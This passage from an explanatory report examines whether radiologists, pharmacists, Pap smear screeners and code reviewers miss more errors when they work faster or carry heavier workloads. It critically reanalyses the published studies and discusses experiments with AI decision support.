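Lazic and Ivanovic both compared radiologists with themselves, so their results don't show whether naturally fast readers miss more. Obaro and colleagues provide some evidence that they do. Among the seven radiologists who searched CT scans for polyps, each 16% increase in average time went with a 1% increase in the rate of confirmed polyps. The researchers measured each radiologist's time against the average at their own hospital. Between the two hospitals, the pattern was reversed. Radiologists at the slower one averaged 34.6 minutes on scans they called clear and found polyps in 9.5% of patients, while those at the faster one averaged 17.4 minutes and found them in 12.2%. The slower radiologists may have spent more time examining organs other than the bowel, and the two hospitals' patients may have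 differed.

### Speeding up during a session

Radiologists tend to get faster as they work through a batch, which gives another way to look for a link between speed and misses. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, reanalysed six earlier experiments, combining two of them because their methods were similar. The table shows the changes from the start to the end of a session, with detection and false alarms in percentage points. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes in those two columns.

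| Session | Time per case | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 women's mammograms | −16% | +15* | −8* |
| 50 women's mammograms | −23% | −7 | −7 |
| 60 bone X-rays | −18% | −1 | −27* |
| 100 chest X-rays | not recorded | −8* | −5 |
| 100 chest CT scans | −9% | −41* | −3 |

Detection fell most on the CT scans, where readers sped up least, and it rose in the shortest session, so speeding up was probably not the main cause of misses. The CT experiment fixed the scrolling speed and limited the time per case, which may have made it harder to stay attentive.

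The sessions differed in too many ways for this to be a strong test, and they came from experiments designed for other purposes. Between 41% and 76% of the cases contained the abnormality readers were looking for, far more than in screening. The bone X-rays also became harder halfway through, which the researchers had to correct for statistically.

Evidence from actual screening also suggests that speeding up causes few misses. The English mammogram readers sped up without measurably missing more cancers. In Norway, the number of cancers caught fell by 5%. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings to check whether faster reading could explain the fall. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, faster reading accounted for 17% of the fall, or less than 1% of the cancers caught. They add that English readers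 spent longer on each case than Norwegian readers, which may be why speeding up did less harm in England.

Radiologists may also find less later in the day, even when they don't read faster. Obaro and colleagues report that polyp detection fell from 12.3% on the first bowel scan of the day to 7.6% on the fifth and later ones, a drop of about 40%. The pattern was consistent across the two hospitals, and at one of them the average time on scans without a reported polyp did not change during the day. This suggests that fatigue can reduce detection even when review time stays the same.

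### Reading times with AI

*Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a systematic review, found that few studies of AI assistance recorded how long radiologists took, and those that did defined reporting time differently. With AI support, average time fell from 170 seconds to 66 in one study, hardly changed in another (from 157 seconds to 150), and rose from 4.03 minutes to 4.66 in a third.

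The fall to 66 seconds is a larger cut than the one in the New Jersey experiment, but that doesn't mean those radiologists missed more. Software that marks suspicious areas can shorten the search for a cancer, but it can also lead radiologists to neglect unmarked areas. To distinguish these effects, researchers would have to look at the cancers the software missed and count how many radiologists caught with and without its help.

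AI can also save time by replacing a reading, and the estimated saving then depends on how long a reading normally takes. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026) used data from 438,484 mammogram readings in Norway. The mean reading time was 41 seconds and the median was 25, excluding readings longer than ten minutes. To avoid underestimating the work, the researchers assumed one minute per reading. This raises the total from about 5,000 hours at the measured mean to about 7,300, which makes the potential saving look larger.

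### The dispute over limits

Supporters of limits have better evidence on workload than on reading speed. In *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) counted the errors that quality checks found at one medical centre over about six years and grouped them by how many scans the radiologist read that shift.

| Scans read in the shift | Errors found per 1,000 scans |
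|---|---|
| 19 or fewer | 1.34 |
| 20 to 28 | 1.88 |
| 29 or more | 2.60 |

The researchers recommend a limit of 19 to 26 scans per shift. They estimate that a limit of 19 could reduce errors by 57%, but going from the overall rate of 2.36 per 1,000 to 1.34 is a 43% reduction. Even that reduction depends on the limit giving every shift the error rate of today's quiet ones.

Counting errors per scan matters because a shift with more scans has more chances to contain an error. Health Imaging's *Experts call for guidelines limiting interpretations during busy shifts* covered an earlier analysis by Ivanovic's group, in which shifts with an error averaged 46.58 scans, compared with 34.09 for error-free shifts. If shifts averaged 34 scans with a standard deviation of 20, and every scan carried the same risk of error, shifts with an error would average about 46 scans. Nearly the whole gap could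 therefore appear even if busy shifts did not raise the risk per scan.

The 2024 analysis avoids that problem but has others. Its checks found 2.4 errors per 1,000 scans, although the paper cites estimates that radiologists make major errors in 2% to 6% of cases, or 20 to 60 per 1,000. The researchers did not account for the difficulty of the scans or the length of the shift, even though 26 scans are a heavier load in six hours than in twelve. If busy shifts contained more simple scans, the comparison understates the effect of workload. The researchers also chose their cutoffs by searching for those that best separated high error rates from low, so errors don't necessarily jump at the 19th or 26th scan.

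Some professional bodies already recommend limits. Ivanovic and colleagues cite a 2012 guideline from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists of up to six CT or MRI scans an hour, or two if they are complex, and a 2022 Japanese guideline of up to four. Over a nine-hour shift, the general British limit would allow 54 scans and the Japanese limit 36, both well above the American proposal of 19 to 26. Besides their proposed minimum time, Obaro and colleagues suggest reading no more than four bowel scans in a row without a break. The American College of Radiology has issued no such limits.

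Alexander and colleagues accept that heavier workloads, faster reading and longer shifts will almost certainly reduce accuracy at some point. They oppose mandatory limits because nobody knows where that point is, and it probably varies between radiologists and types of scan. They also warn that slowing radiologists down could cause new errors by leading them to doubt correct findings. In one study they cite, trainees' observations late in their search of an image were more likely to be false alarms than real findings.

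Limits on reading speed can also conflict with limits on shift length. If radiologists spend longer on each scan and the number of scans stays the same, shifts get longer, which may increase fatigue. Limiting shifts as well would leave some scans unread unless the hospital hired more radiologists. Obaro and colleagues favour limits but agree that leaving a scan unread is worse than reading it imperfectly. A department that averages 34 scans a shift would need about 30% more shifts to bring the average down to 26, and nearly 80% more to reach 19.

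Alexander and colleagues cite the 80-hour weekly limit for American trainee doctors as a warning. The doctor who led the commission behind the limit later wrote that he had arrived at the number by "informal reasoning". Trainees slept better and felt less tired under the limit, but a meta-analysis found no consistent benefit to patient safety.

Their objections are more convincing against a universal minimum time per scan than against any limit on workload. A scan with an obvious tumour and one with a barely visible tumour need very different amounts of time, so a single minimum would be too long for one or too short for the other. A workload limit lets radiologists decide how to divide their time. The lack of proof for a particular limit doesn't show that current workloads are safe. But the 2024 data can't show that a limit would prevent errors, because the researchers observed shifts of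 different sizes without changing them.

Any limit also needs an agreed way to count work. *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training* (2025), a European paper, says there is no standard measure and that sites often calculate workload in ways that make it look larger. Ivanovic and colleagues counted an MRI of the head and an MRI of its blood vessels as two scans, even when the patient had them together. Another hospital could count them as one and fit more work under the same limit.

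Limits on how long radiologists read without a break have less support, at least in breast screening. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts read up to 200 women's mammograms in a row if they wish, but caution that their findings may not hold for other tasks.

### Seconds per image in court

In the Florida malpractice claim over a missed head bleed, the radiologist went through 691 images at an average of 0.56 seconds each. The family's lawyer told a reporter that this pace "is insanity," according to Health Imaging's *Seconds spent interpreting CT scans results in $2M settlement to widow*.

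Calculating seconds per image treats a CT scan as a stack of separate photographs. In the ACR Bulletin, the radiologist and lawyer Michael Raskin explained that radiologists scroll through the images much as they would watch a film, looking for something that stands out. The number of images also depends on how the scanner's software divides the data. Alexander and colleagues point out that one-millimetre slices produce five times as many images as five-millimetre slices of the same body part. A rule based on seconds per image would therefore require five times as long for the thin slices, with no evidence that the extra time improves accuracy. Many scans also include several versions of the same data, some of which radiologists consult only when they have a question.

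They also argue that reading an image in less than a second is normal practice. From typical productivity figures, they estimate that an American radiologist in private practice reads the equivalent of 34 abdominal CT scans a day. At 679 images per scan, a seven-hour day leaves 1.1 seconds per image, or 0.86 seconds if interruptions and breaks take up 90 minutes. The estimate matters legally because courts judge negligence partly by what competent doctors ordinarily do, but it isn't evidence that the pace is safe, since a whole profession could be reading too fast. The Florida radiologist spent about a third less time per image than the lower estimate.

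A more recent case involved reading times for whole scans. In March 2025, a Georgia jury awarded $15.5 million to the estate of a man who lost the use of his limbs after a radiologist reported a scan of his spine as normal. According to Radiology Business' *Criticisms over teleradiologist's quick CT read convince jury*, an audit showed that the radiologist had read two CT scans in about five minutes. The family's lawyer compared this with a New Zealand study in which radiologists averaged more than 15 minutes for the same two types of scan.

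That comparison doesn't depend on how many images the software produced, but a few very long readings can raise an average so much that ordinary ones look hasty. To judge whether five minutes was unusual, a jury would need to know how often competent radiologists read such scans that quickly.

Comparing the time spent on a scan with the same radiologist's usual time for similar scans is fairer, because it accounts for differences in skill and working style. Lazic made that comparison in London and found that reports with a miss had taken about as long as those without one.

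## Do pharmacists and Pap smear screeners miss more on heavier workloads?

A hospital pharmacist usually reviews a doctor's drug order before the patient receives the drug. As *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* describes, the pharmacist checks the dose, how often and for how long the patient will take the drug, and whether it should be swallowed, injected or given some other way. Whether these are right depends on the patient's age, sex, weight, kidney function, allergies and other medicines. A pharmacist may spot a tenfold overdose from the order alone, but will miss a normal dose that is too high for someone with failing kidneys unless they look at the blood results.

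Pharmacists also make a simpler check after someone has filled the prescription, comparing the pills in the bottle with the drug on the label.

### Errors per shift and errors per order

A busy pharmacy shift, like a busy radiology shift, will contain more errors even if every order gets the same care. To find out whether busy pharmacists check less well, researchers need at least the number of errors per order.

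*Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, a thesis on a large hospital in Houston, covers a year in which 50 pharmacists verified 1,887,751 orders and the voluntary reporting system recorded 92 errors. According to Pharmacy Times, the error rate was 2.58 per 100 shifts when pharmacists verified 100 to 200 orders, 8.44 when they verified 201 to 400, and 11.11 when they verified more than 400. The magazine presented this as evidence that a heavier workload makes pharmacists more likely to make errors.

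In the published error rates, a "shift" probably means a shift of the whole department rather than of one pharmacist. At the overall rate of 4.87 errors per 100,000 orders, a pharmacist who verified 300 orders a shift would have made about 1.5 errors per 100 shifts, not the published 8.44. Three department shifts a day for 366 days makes 1,098 shifts, and 92 errors in 1,098 shifts is 8.4 per 100, which is inside the published range. If so, only two sets of whole numbers reproduce all three rates, and the quietest shifts account for only four of the 92 errors in one set and six in the other.

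The risk per order then depends on how many pharmacists were working. The table uses assumed averages of 150, 300 and 450 orders per pharmacist in the three groups, and compares constant staffing with staffing that rises on busy shifts.

| Orders per pharmacist | Errors per 100 shifts | Errors per 100,000 orders, with five pharmacists on every shift | Errors per 100,000 orders, with four, five and six pharmacists |
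|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 2.58 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| 201 to 400 | 8.44 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Over 400 | 11.11 | 4.9 | 4.1 |

In the Houston figures, errors per shift more than quadruple from the quietest shifts to the busiest. Errors per order rise by about 44% if staffing was constant, but fall slightly if busy shifts had more pharmacists. The figures therefore can't show that pharmacists checked each order less well when they were busier.

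Another weakness is that the study includes only errors that someone noticed and chose to report. Duplicate orders for pneumococcal vaccine made up 13% of them, perhaps because a duplicate is easy to spot afterwards, whereas a slightly excessive dose may never be noticed. Kevin Garey, one of the researchers, told Pharmacy Times that the process was "remarkably safe", but one reported error in about 20,500 orders could also mean that most errors went unreported. Underreporting could also vary with workload, since busy staff have less time to file reports. The study has no detection rate because nobody counted the faulty orders that pharmacists stopped.

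Reports of dispensing errors can be unreliable. In *Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services*, Shao, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied two large hospitals in Taiwan with the same reporting system and almost the same workload, 51 and 52 prescriptions per pharmacist per working day. One hospital recorded 13 dispensing errors per 10,000 prescriptions and the other recorded 1. Some of that gap may be real, but differences in reporting probably account for much of it.

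The Taiwanese study is more useful for measuring how often pharmacists suggested a change to a prescription. Each additional prescription per pharmacist per day was associated with about 2% fewer suggestions per 10,000 prescriptions. Because this is a rate per prescription, volume alone can't explain the drop. Pharmacists with heavier workloads also responded less often to problems the hospital's software had already flagged, so a heavy workload may limit what people do about warnings as well as what they notice.

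Some of the lost suggestions were not missed errors. With each extra daily prescription, suggestions that doctors accepted fell by about 2% and suggestions that doctors rejected fell by about 6%. Rejected suggestions made up 11% of the total but roughly a third of the decline. Pharmacists with more time seem to have found more real problems and also flagged more readily. The hospitals paid up to 100 Taiwan dollars (about $3) per suggestion, which gave pharmacists a reason to raise doubtful points when they had time.

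The dispensing errors showed no consistent relationship with workload. From 2012 to 2015 they were less common when workload was high, but from 2016 to 2018 they were slightly more common when it was high.

American community pharmacies with heavier workloads were more likely to dispense potentially harmful drug combinations. *Pharmacist workload and pharmacy characteristics* (Malone, Abarca and colleagues, 2007) combined a survey of pharmacies in 18 metropolitan areas with insurance claims. Each extra prescription per pharmacist per hour was associated with about a 3% higher risk of dispensing such a combination. If the increases compound, ten more prescriptions an hour would correspond to a risk about a third higher.

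The study compared busy pharmacies with quiet ones, which may differ in other ways. Staffing and automation also predicted how often pharmacies dispensed combinations of interacting drugs. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Pharmacist workload and pharmacy characteristics* (2010), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, the study did not address whether the combinations harmed anyone. Some may have been deliberate, because a doctor can prescribe two interacting drugs and monitor the patient.

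None of these studies measured how long pharmacists spent on each order. In screen recordings at an academic medical centre, pharmacists averaged 8 seconds on simple orders, 24 on moderately complex ones and 19 on the most complex. These differences were not statistically significant in the main analysis, but each group contained only 30 orders and the times varied widely, so complexity may still affect review time. The recordings were not used to measure errors.

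A pharmacist who verified 400 orders in an eight-hour shift and did nothing else would have 72 seconds for each order. If Houston's pharmacists worked at roughly the recorded speeds, verification took up only part of even a busy shift. Interruptions and other duties could then matter more than the time available per order.

### Checking pills with advice from AI

Experiments with known errors can measure both how long pharmacists take and what they catch. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 pharmacists to compare photographs of filled bottles with reference pictures of the correct pills. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with advice from an AI system, and 24 bottles in each set contained the wrong drug. The researchers chose cases in which the advice was right only 79% of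 the time, although the system's normal accuracy was above 98%.

Half of the pharmacists saw only whether the AI thought that the pills matched in colour, shape and markings. The other half also saw a chart of how confident it was. Combining the cases of good and bad advice in the proportions in which they appeared gives these results:

| Help | Wrong fills caught | Correct fills rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
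| None | 81% | 5% | 2.5 |
| AI advice | 91% | 5% | 3.0 |
| AI advice with confidence chart | 95% | 8% | 3.1 |

The pharmacists who saw the confidence chart caught the most wrong fills, and they were faster than those who saw only the advice. When the AI correctly flagged a wrong fill, they took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 for the advice-only group. Judging the two groups by time spent reviewing would therefore have favored the one that caught fewer wrong fills.

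The two groups differed mostly in how readily they rejected pills. Their d′ was almost the same, so the chart made pharmacists more cautious but not much better at telling right pills from wrong ones. The group that saw the chart was also about seven years younger on average, which could explain some of its speed. Both groups told right pills from wrong ones better with AI than without it, though the researchers used different photographs for the unaided checks.

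Lester and colleagues also concluded that the chart protected pharmacists against bad advice, but the difference they found is far too small to establish this. When the AI approved a wrong fill, pharmacists who saw the chart rejected it 83.3% of the time, against 76.7% for the others. Each group had 15 pharmacists, and each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the percentages correspond to 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30.

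Eye tracking in the same experiment shows why review time can be a misleading measure of attention. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that pharmacists with the confidence chart looked at the photograph of the filled bottle for a median of 0.92 seconds, compared with 0.80 seconds for those with only the advice, even though they spent less time on the review overall. The tracking relied on ordinary webcams, so the exact times are uncertain.

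Pharmacists looked at the pills for a median of 1.30 seconds when the AI's advice was wrong and 0.81 seconds when it was right, probably because wrong advice conflicted with what they saw. In a log of such checks, long reviews would tend to coincide with bad advice, even if looking longer helped pharmacists overrule it.

In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) later showed 50 pharmacists the AI's advice either before they decided or only if it contradicted a decision they had already made. The software recorded response times, but the main outcome was trust, not whether either arrangement helped pharmacists catch more wrong fills. Pharmacists lost the most trust when the AI wrongly challenged a correct approval.

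### Asking Pap smear screeners to speed up

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix. A technician called a cytotechnologist examines it for abnormal cells, some of which could develop into cancer. In many American laboratories, a computer first scans the slide and picks out the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. One common system, ThinPrep, shows the cytotechnologist 22 small areas. The cytotechnologist can pass the slide if they all look normal, but must review the whole slide manually if any looks abnormal.

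A hurried cytotechnologist can save time in this two-step process by looking at the 22 areas more quickly or by deciding more often that they don't justify a full review.

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, tested what happens when the same people speed up. They took three cytotechnologists with different levels of experience off all other duties at an Indianapolis laboratory. The cytotechnologists worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. For the last two weeks, they each tried to meet a personal target about 15% above that faster pace. Colleagues rescreened all 9,667 slides.

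| | Usual pace | As fast as felt safe | With a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 88 | 103 | 118 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Abnormal slides found, first screener | 10.4% | 12.1% | 9.8% |
| Second screener | 9.0% | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| Third screener | 11.7% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| All three | 10.4% | 9.2% | 8.6% |

The third screener was the fastest at the start, taking 4.6 minutes per slide, and found the largest share of abnormal slides, but found a much smaller share after speeding up. Comparing the screeners with each other would have suggested that speed did no harm, even though comparing each screener's results at different speeds suggested that it did. Three people are too few to establish a general pattern.

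The published paper gives the last figure as 8.3% instead of 8.6%, but neither of its counts of abnormal slides produces 8.3%. It lists 300 abnormal slides out of 3,107, which is 9.7%, while the three screeners' totals add up to 267, or 8.6%. The screeners' totals are more credible because each one matches the percentage given for that screener. The paper also puts the probability of such a large change by chance below 0.1%, but it is about 2% with 267 abnormal slides and about 33% with 300.

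Screeners may have found fewer abnormal slides later because those slides contained fewer abnormalities, so the rescreening is better evidence of whether they missed more. Colleagues found 11 missed abnormal slides from the first phase and 21 from the last. Misses rose from 3.8% to 7.0% of the number of abnormal slides the screeners had found. A difference that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

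Elsheikh and colleagues argued that the true difference was larger. An earlier study had estimated that rescreening catches only about 30% of misses, so they tripled both counts, which reduced the probability to below 1%. Tripling is a reasonable way to estimate how many slides the screeners missed, and it implies their detection rate fell from roughly 89% to 80%. But it can't make the result more statistically certain, because the test then counts dozens of misses that nobody observed.

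The screeners also changed what they counted as abnormal. Most of the fall was in atypical squamous cells, a category for cells that look slightly unusual but may be harmless. Among women placed in this category, the share with high-risk human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer, rose from 47.6% to 58.6%. Elsheikh and colleagues took this as a sign that the screeners were overlooking mild abnormalities.

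The counts allow a less worrying interpretation. Per 1,000 slides, the screeners found about 32 women with atypical cells and HPV at their usual pace, and about 33 when they had a target. The number with atypical cells but no HPV fell from about 35 to 24, so nearly all the lost atypical-cell findings were in women at low risk. The screeners had become stricter about what they flagged (in signal detection terms, they had raised their criterion), and some of what they stopped flagging may have been false alarms. However, they also missed more slides that colleagues judged abnormal.

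Interviews afterwards fit this account. The screeners admitted ignoring subtle signs that would usually have led them to review a whole slide, and full reviews fell from 25.2% of slides to 20.1%. They stopped glancing outside the selected areas and no longer asked colleagues about hard cases. Sometimes they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They felt guilty about thinking less about the patients and did not believe they could keep up the pace.

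The screeners knew that colleagues would check everything, which may have made them less careful. Every fast phase also came after the slow one, so tiredness from weeks of the same work could have contributed. A stronger experiment would have alternated fast and slow weeks. But the change in pace was deliberate, so the comparison doesn't depend on who happened to work quickly.

Levi and colleagues repeated the design with three other cytotechnologists and a different imaging system. Elsheikh reports in a presentation that the cytotechnologists' time per slide fell from 5.5 minutes to 3.7, full reviews from 38% of slides to 19%, and abnormal findings from 15.5% to 10.5%. They also missed more abnormalities, but the size of the increase is unclear because Elsheikh describes a rise from 1% to 6.9% as a 60% increase, when it would be nearly sevenfold.

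Both experiments made people work faster than usual, so neither tested whether screeners would find more if they spent six or seven minutes on each slide instead of five.

### The American limit on slides

US law allows a cytotechnologist to screen at most 100 slides in 24 hours. A slide counts as half if the cytotechnologist looks only at the areas a computer chose, and as one and a half if they also review the whole slide manually. Someone who never needed to do a full review could therefore screen 200 slides a day.

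Elsheikh calculates that screening 200 slides in eight hours allows 144 seconds per slide. Handling the slide and using the computer take 91 of those, leaving 53 seconds to look at the 22 areas, or 2.4 seconds each. At 100 slides a day, the same calculation gives 8.9 seconds per area.

The higher figure came from the manufacturer's trial of ThinPrep, which involved eight cytotechnologists. The highest average was 230 slides per eight-hour day, but nobody screened that many. The company extrapolated the number from a cytotechnologist who screened for less than five hours a day.

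A full review counts three times as much toward the limit as a quick look, which gives screeners an incentive to do fewer full reviews. A cytotechnologist can screen about 143 slides before reaching the limit if 20% get a full review, and about 189 if only 3% do. Hurried screeners in both experiments cut back on full reviews anyway.

Screeners in both experiments stayed well below the legal maximum. Counted the official way, the Indianapolis screeners went from about 66 slides a day to 83, and those in the Levi study from about 67 to 79. Any additional misses at the faster pace would therefore have happened at legal workloads.

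In *American Society of Cytopathology workload recommendations for automated Pap test screening* (Elsheikh, Austin and colleagues, 2013), a professional task force proposed that laboratories average no more than 70 slides a day per cytotechnologist. It also recommended at most seven hours of screening a day and full reviews of at least 15% of slides, or twice the share with abnormal cells if that is higher. This minimum limits the incentive to skip full reviews.

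The number 70 fits the two experiments, whose participants worked just below it at their usual pace and above it when hurried, but the experiments don't show that accuracy changes at exactly that point. Elsheikh (2015) also describes a review of studies comparing the ThinPrep system with ordinary screening. The system helped people find more serious abnormalities at 60 to 103 slides a day, counting every slide as one, but not above that. The task force intended 70 as an average for a laboratory, since some people and some slides need more time than others.

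Elsheikh quotes a 2010 alert in which the Food and Drug Administration told laboratories not to expect staff to reach the maximum workload or judge them against it. Laboratories may still set individual "expectations" that are not formally quotas. The Indianapolis researchers told their screeners that there was no quota, but the screeners set one for themselves, and two used a timer to keep up.

The evidence the task force reviewed does not show whether the legal limit improves detection, because none of it compared laboratories with and without a limit. The task force had the manufacturers' trials, other studies of screening speed, a survey of laboratories and the two experiments. A limit can only help where people would otherwise exceed it. In the survey, 88% of laboratories outside hospitals averaged no more than 120 slides a day, and every hospital laboratory averaged no more than 100,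 counting each slide as one. If a fifth of the slides got a full review, 120 slides would count as only 84 toward the legal limit of 100. Large commercial laboratories, where a limit might make more difference, hardly took part in the survey.

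## Does slower code review find more defects?

On most software teams, a colleague reads each change to a program before it takes effect. The programmer submits the change as a pull request, a proposed set of edits that others can comment on, approve or reject. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of review to code inspection, an older and more formal procedure in which people with assigned roles meet to go through the code together. Reviewers look for defects, or errors in the software, but they also suggest clearer ways to write the code and learn what their colleagues are doing.

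The pace of a code review is easy to measure because software can count the lines, but a line count is a crude measure of the work involved. A reviewer may need an hour for ten lines that handle payments but little thought for a thousand lines that only rename a variable.

### Where the usual advice comes from

Programmers often hear that they should review 200 to 400 lines at a time, go no faster than 500 lines an hour, and stop after 60 to 90 minutes. Conference talks repeat these numbers years after they first appeared. Bingham (2015), in *Making the Case for Review*, gave the same advice but with a stricter limit of 300 lines an hour, and added that reviewers should spend at least five minutes even on a single line.

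The numbers come from a study at Cisco that ended in 2006. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product for ten months. The data covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines per review. That is more than three times the recommended maximum, although a few enormous changes could account for the high average.

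The developers used Code Collaborator, a program that automatically recorded the lines reviewed, hours spent and defects found in each review. Jason Cohen, who conducted the study, founded the company that makes the program, according to his AgileConnection biography. The full account is in SmartBear's ebook *The Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*. On the ebook's download page, SmartBear also invites readers to try the software.

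Cohen's commercial interest is a bigger problem for some findings than for others. A software company has an obvious reason to report that its customers found defects seven times as fast as people using traditional inspections, and the study had no comparison group to support this. It has less reason to favour one reading speed over another, and the problems with the advice about pace are mostly statistical.

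Conley, in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, read the full chapter and found that the defect counts come from much less data than the headline suggests. The researchers didn't fully trust developers' defect logs, so they picked 300 reviews at random and counted defects by reading the discussions. They defined a defect as any code change that would not have happened without the review. They found no defects in 61% of the reviews, and the average was 32 defects per thousand lines.

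### Lines on both axes

Cohen plotted defects found per thousand lines against lines reviewed per hour. Slower reviews found more defects per line, and he concluded that 400 to 500 lines an hour is about as fast as anyone should go. But the number of lines appears in both measurements, on the bottom of one fraction and the top of the other:

defects per line = (defects per hour) ÷ (lines per hour)

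If reviewers find defects at a steady rate per hour, then the faster they review, the fewer defects they find per line. For example, if three people each review a different change for one hour and each find ten defects, the person with the longest change has found the fewest defects per line.

| Lines in the change | Lines per hour | Defects found | Defects per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 10 | 50 |
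| 500 | 500 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

On Cohen's measure, the person who read 200 lines was five times as effective as the person who read 1,000. That may be true if the 1,000-line change contained 50 defects, since its reviewer found ten and missed 40. But if most of its lines were routine and it contained only ten defects, its reviewer caught them all. The chart would look the same in both cases, because nobody knows how many defects each change contained.

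The Cisco reviews seem to have roughly followed this pattern. Conley quotes the chapter's conclusion that reviewers found a constant number of defects per hour "regardless of external factors," and 94% of reviews found fewer than 20 defects an hour, whatever their size.

Slower review may still find more defects even if the hourly rate is steady. A reviewer who kept finding ten defects an hour in the same thousand lines would find 50 in five hours. But a similar rate across different changes doesn't show that the rate would hold within one change, and the detection curve suggests that it would drop.

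The steady rate also explains where the recommended limit falls. According to Conley, reviewers slower than 400 lines an hour were above average in defects per line, and 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour were below average. Cohen tells readers to expect about 15 defects an hour. A reviewer who finds 15 an hour will fall below the average of 32 per thousand lines when reading faster than about 470 lines an hour, whatever share of the defects they catch. The 87% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because 61% of all reviews found nothing, so at least that many would be below average at any speed.

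Cohen's advice on the size of a review has the same weakness, because he plotted defects per line against the number of lines. One defect found in a ten-line change counts as 100 per thousand lines. A reviewer would have to find 50 defects in a 500-line change to match that rate.

As in radiology, finding defects may also have slowed some reviews, since reviewers have to describe each defect and may discuss it with the code's author.

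Another result from the same study shows that defects per line is an ambiguous measure. In about 15% of reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and these reviews found hardly any defects. Cohen took few defects per line as a sign of poor reviewing when people read quickly, but here he took it as a sign of good code, reasoning that authors who explain their work notice their own mistakes. He had read 300 of the annotated reviews and found that reviewers often argued with the notes or asked about other parts of the code. Conley suspected that the notes had made reviewers less critical and wanted to see how often they found defects in the annotated lines, but the chapter doesn't provide that figure.

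The one-hour limit comes partly from a faulty inference in the AgileConnection article, which derives it from limits of 400 lines per review and 400 lines per hour. Someone who reads 400 lines at 200 lines an hour stays within both limits but takes two hours. The chapter's report that reviewers became much less effective after about an hour is better support for the one-hour limit.

The advice may still be good, since people who skim a thousand lines of intricate code in an hour probably miss a lot. But the Cisco study can't show how much they miss, or that anything in particular changes at 400 or 500 lines an hour.

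### Counting the defects that reviewers missed

In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) could estimate how many defects reviewers missed. They used records from the Personal Software Process, a training course in which programmers write a series of small programs and log their time and every defect they find. The programmers review their own code, then compile it (translate it into a form the computer can run) and test it. If a review catches six defects and the later stages reveal four more, the reviewer's detection rate is 60%. This calculation doesn't use the number of lines, so line count can't create a link between pace and detection as it can in the Cisco chart.

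Kemerer and Paulk analysed two datasets of 371 and 246 programs. Slower reviews caught a larger share of the defects, even after the researchers accounted for programmers' ability and other differences in how they worked. At the pace recommended in their course, 200 lines an hour or less, programmers caught more than half of the defects in their code. They caught nearly two-thirds of the defects in their designs, the plans they made before writing the code.

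*An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005), an earlier analysis of data from the course, compared code reviews faster and slower than 200 lines an hour. For programs in C, the average detection rate was 42% in the faster reviews and 52% in the slower ones. For programs in C++, the rates were 44% and 53%.

A difference of about ten percentage points could matter a great deal over thousands of reviews, but it is little help in judging any single one. Detection rates within the same speed group typically differed from the group's average by nearly 30 points. Whether a review met the recommended pace accounted for only about 2% of the variation in detection rates, and even a model that also included ability, program size and time spent writing the code accounted for no more than about 10%. A manager who used logged reading speeds to identify careless reviews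 would often be wrong.

Some of that variation is probably due to small numbers of defects. Many reviews caught either all of them or none, which happens easily when a program has only one or two.

Paulk found "no clear-cut point" at which reviews became much better. In his models, each extra hour per thousand lines was associated with a detection rate two to four percentage points higher. Slowing from 500 lines an hour to 200 adds three hours per thousand lines, so it would raise detection by six to twelve points. If those thousand lines contained 50 defects, the reviewer would catch three to six more, or one or two for each extra hour. The Cisco figure of 15 defects an hour is an average over whole reviews, so it would greatly overstate what a manager could expect from each extra hour.

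Whether three extra hours of review are worthwhile depends on how serious the defects are. Catching one more defect in a program that controls a medical device could easily justify the time. If the defect is in a web page that the team can fix the same afternoon, finding it through testing might take less effort.

The training data still can't prove that slower review causes better detection, because the programmers chose their own pace and may have read slowly on days when they were also careful in other ways. Time spent recording and fixing defects may also have made successful reviews look slower. In Paulk's models, programmers who had taken longer to write a program caught a smaller share of its defects, perhaps because difficult programs were also harder to review. Difficult programs probably take longer to read too, which could hide some of the benefit of going slowly.

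The course also differs from most code review at work because the programs were small and people were checking code they had just written. An author knows what the code is supposed to do but may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the defect. A colleague has to work out the purpose first, so reading at 200 lines an hour may leave less time to look for problems. Defects that testing never revealed don't count as misses, which probably inflates the detection rates.

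### Adding reviewers instead of slowing down

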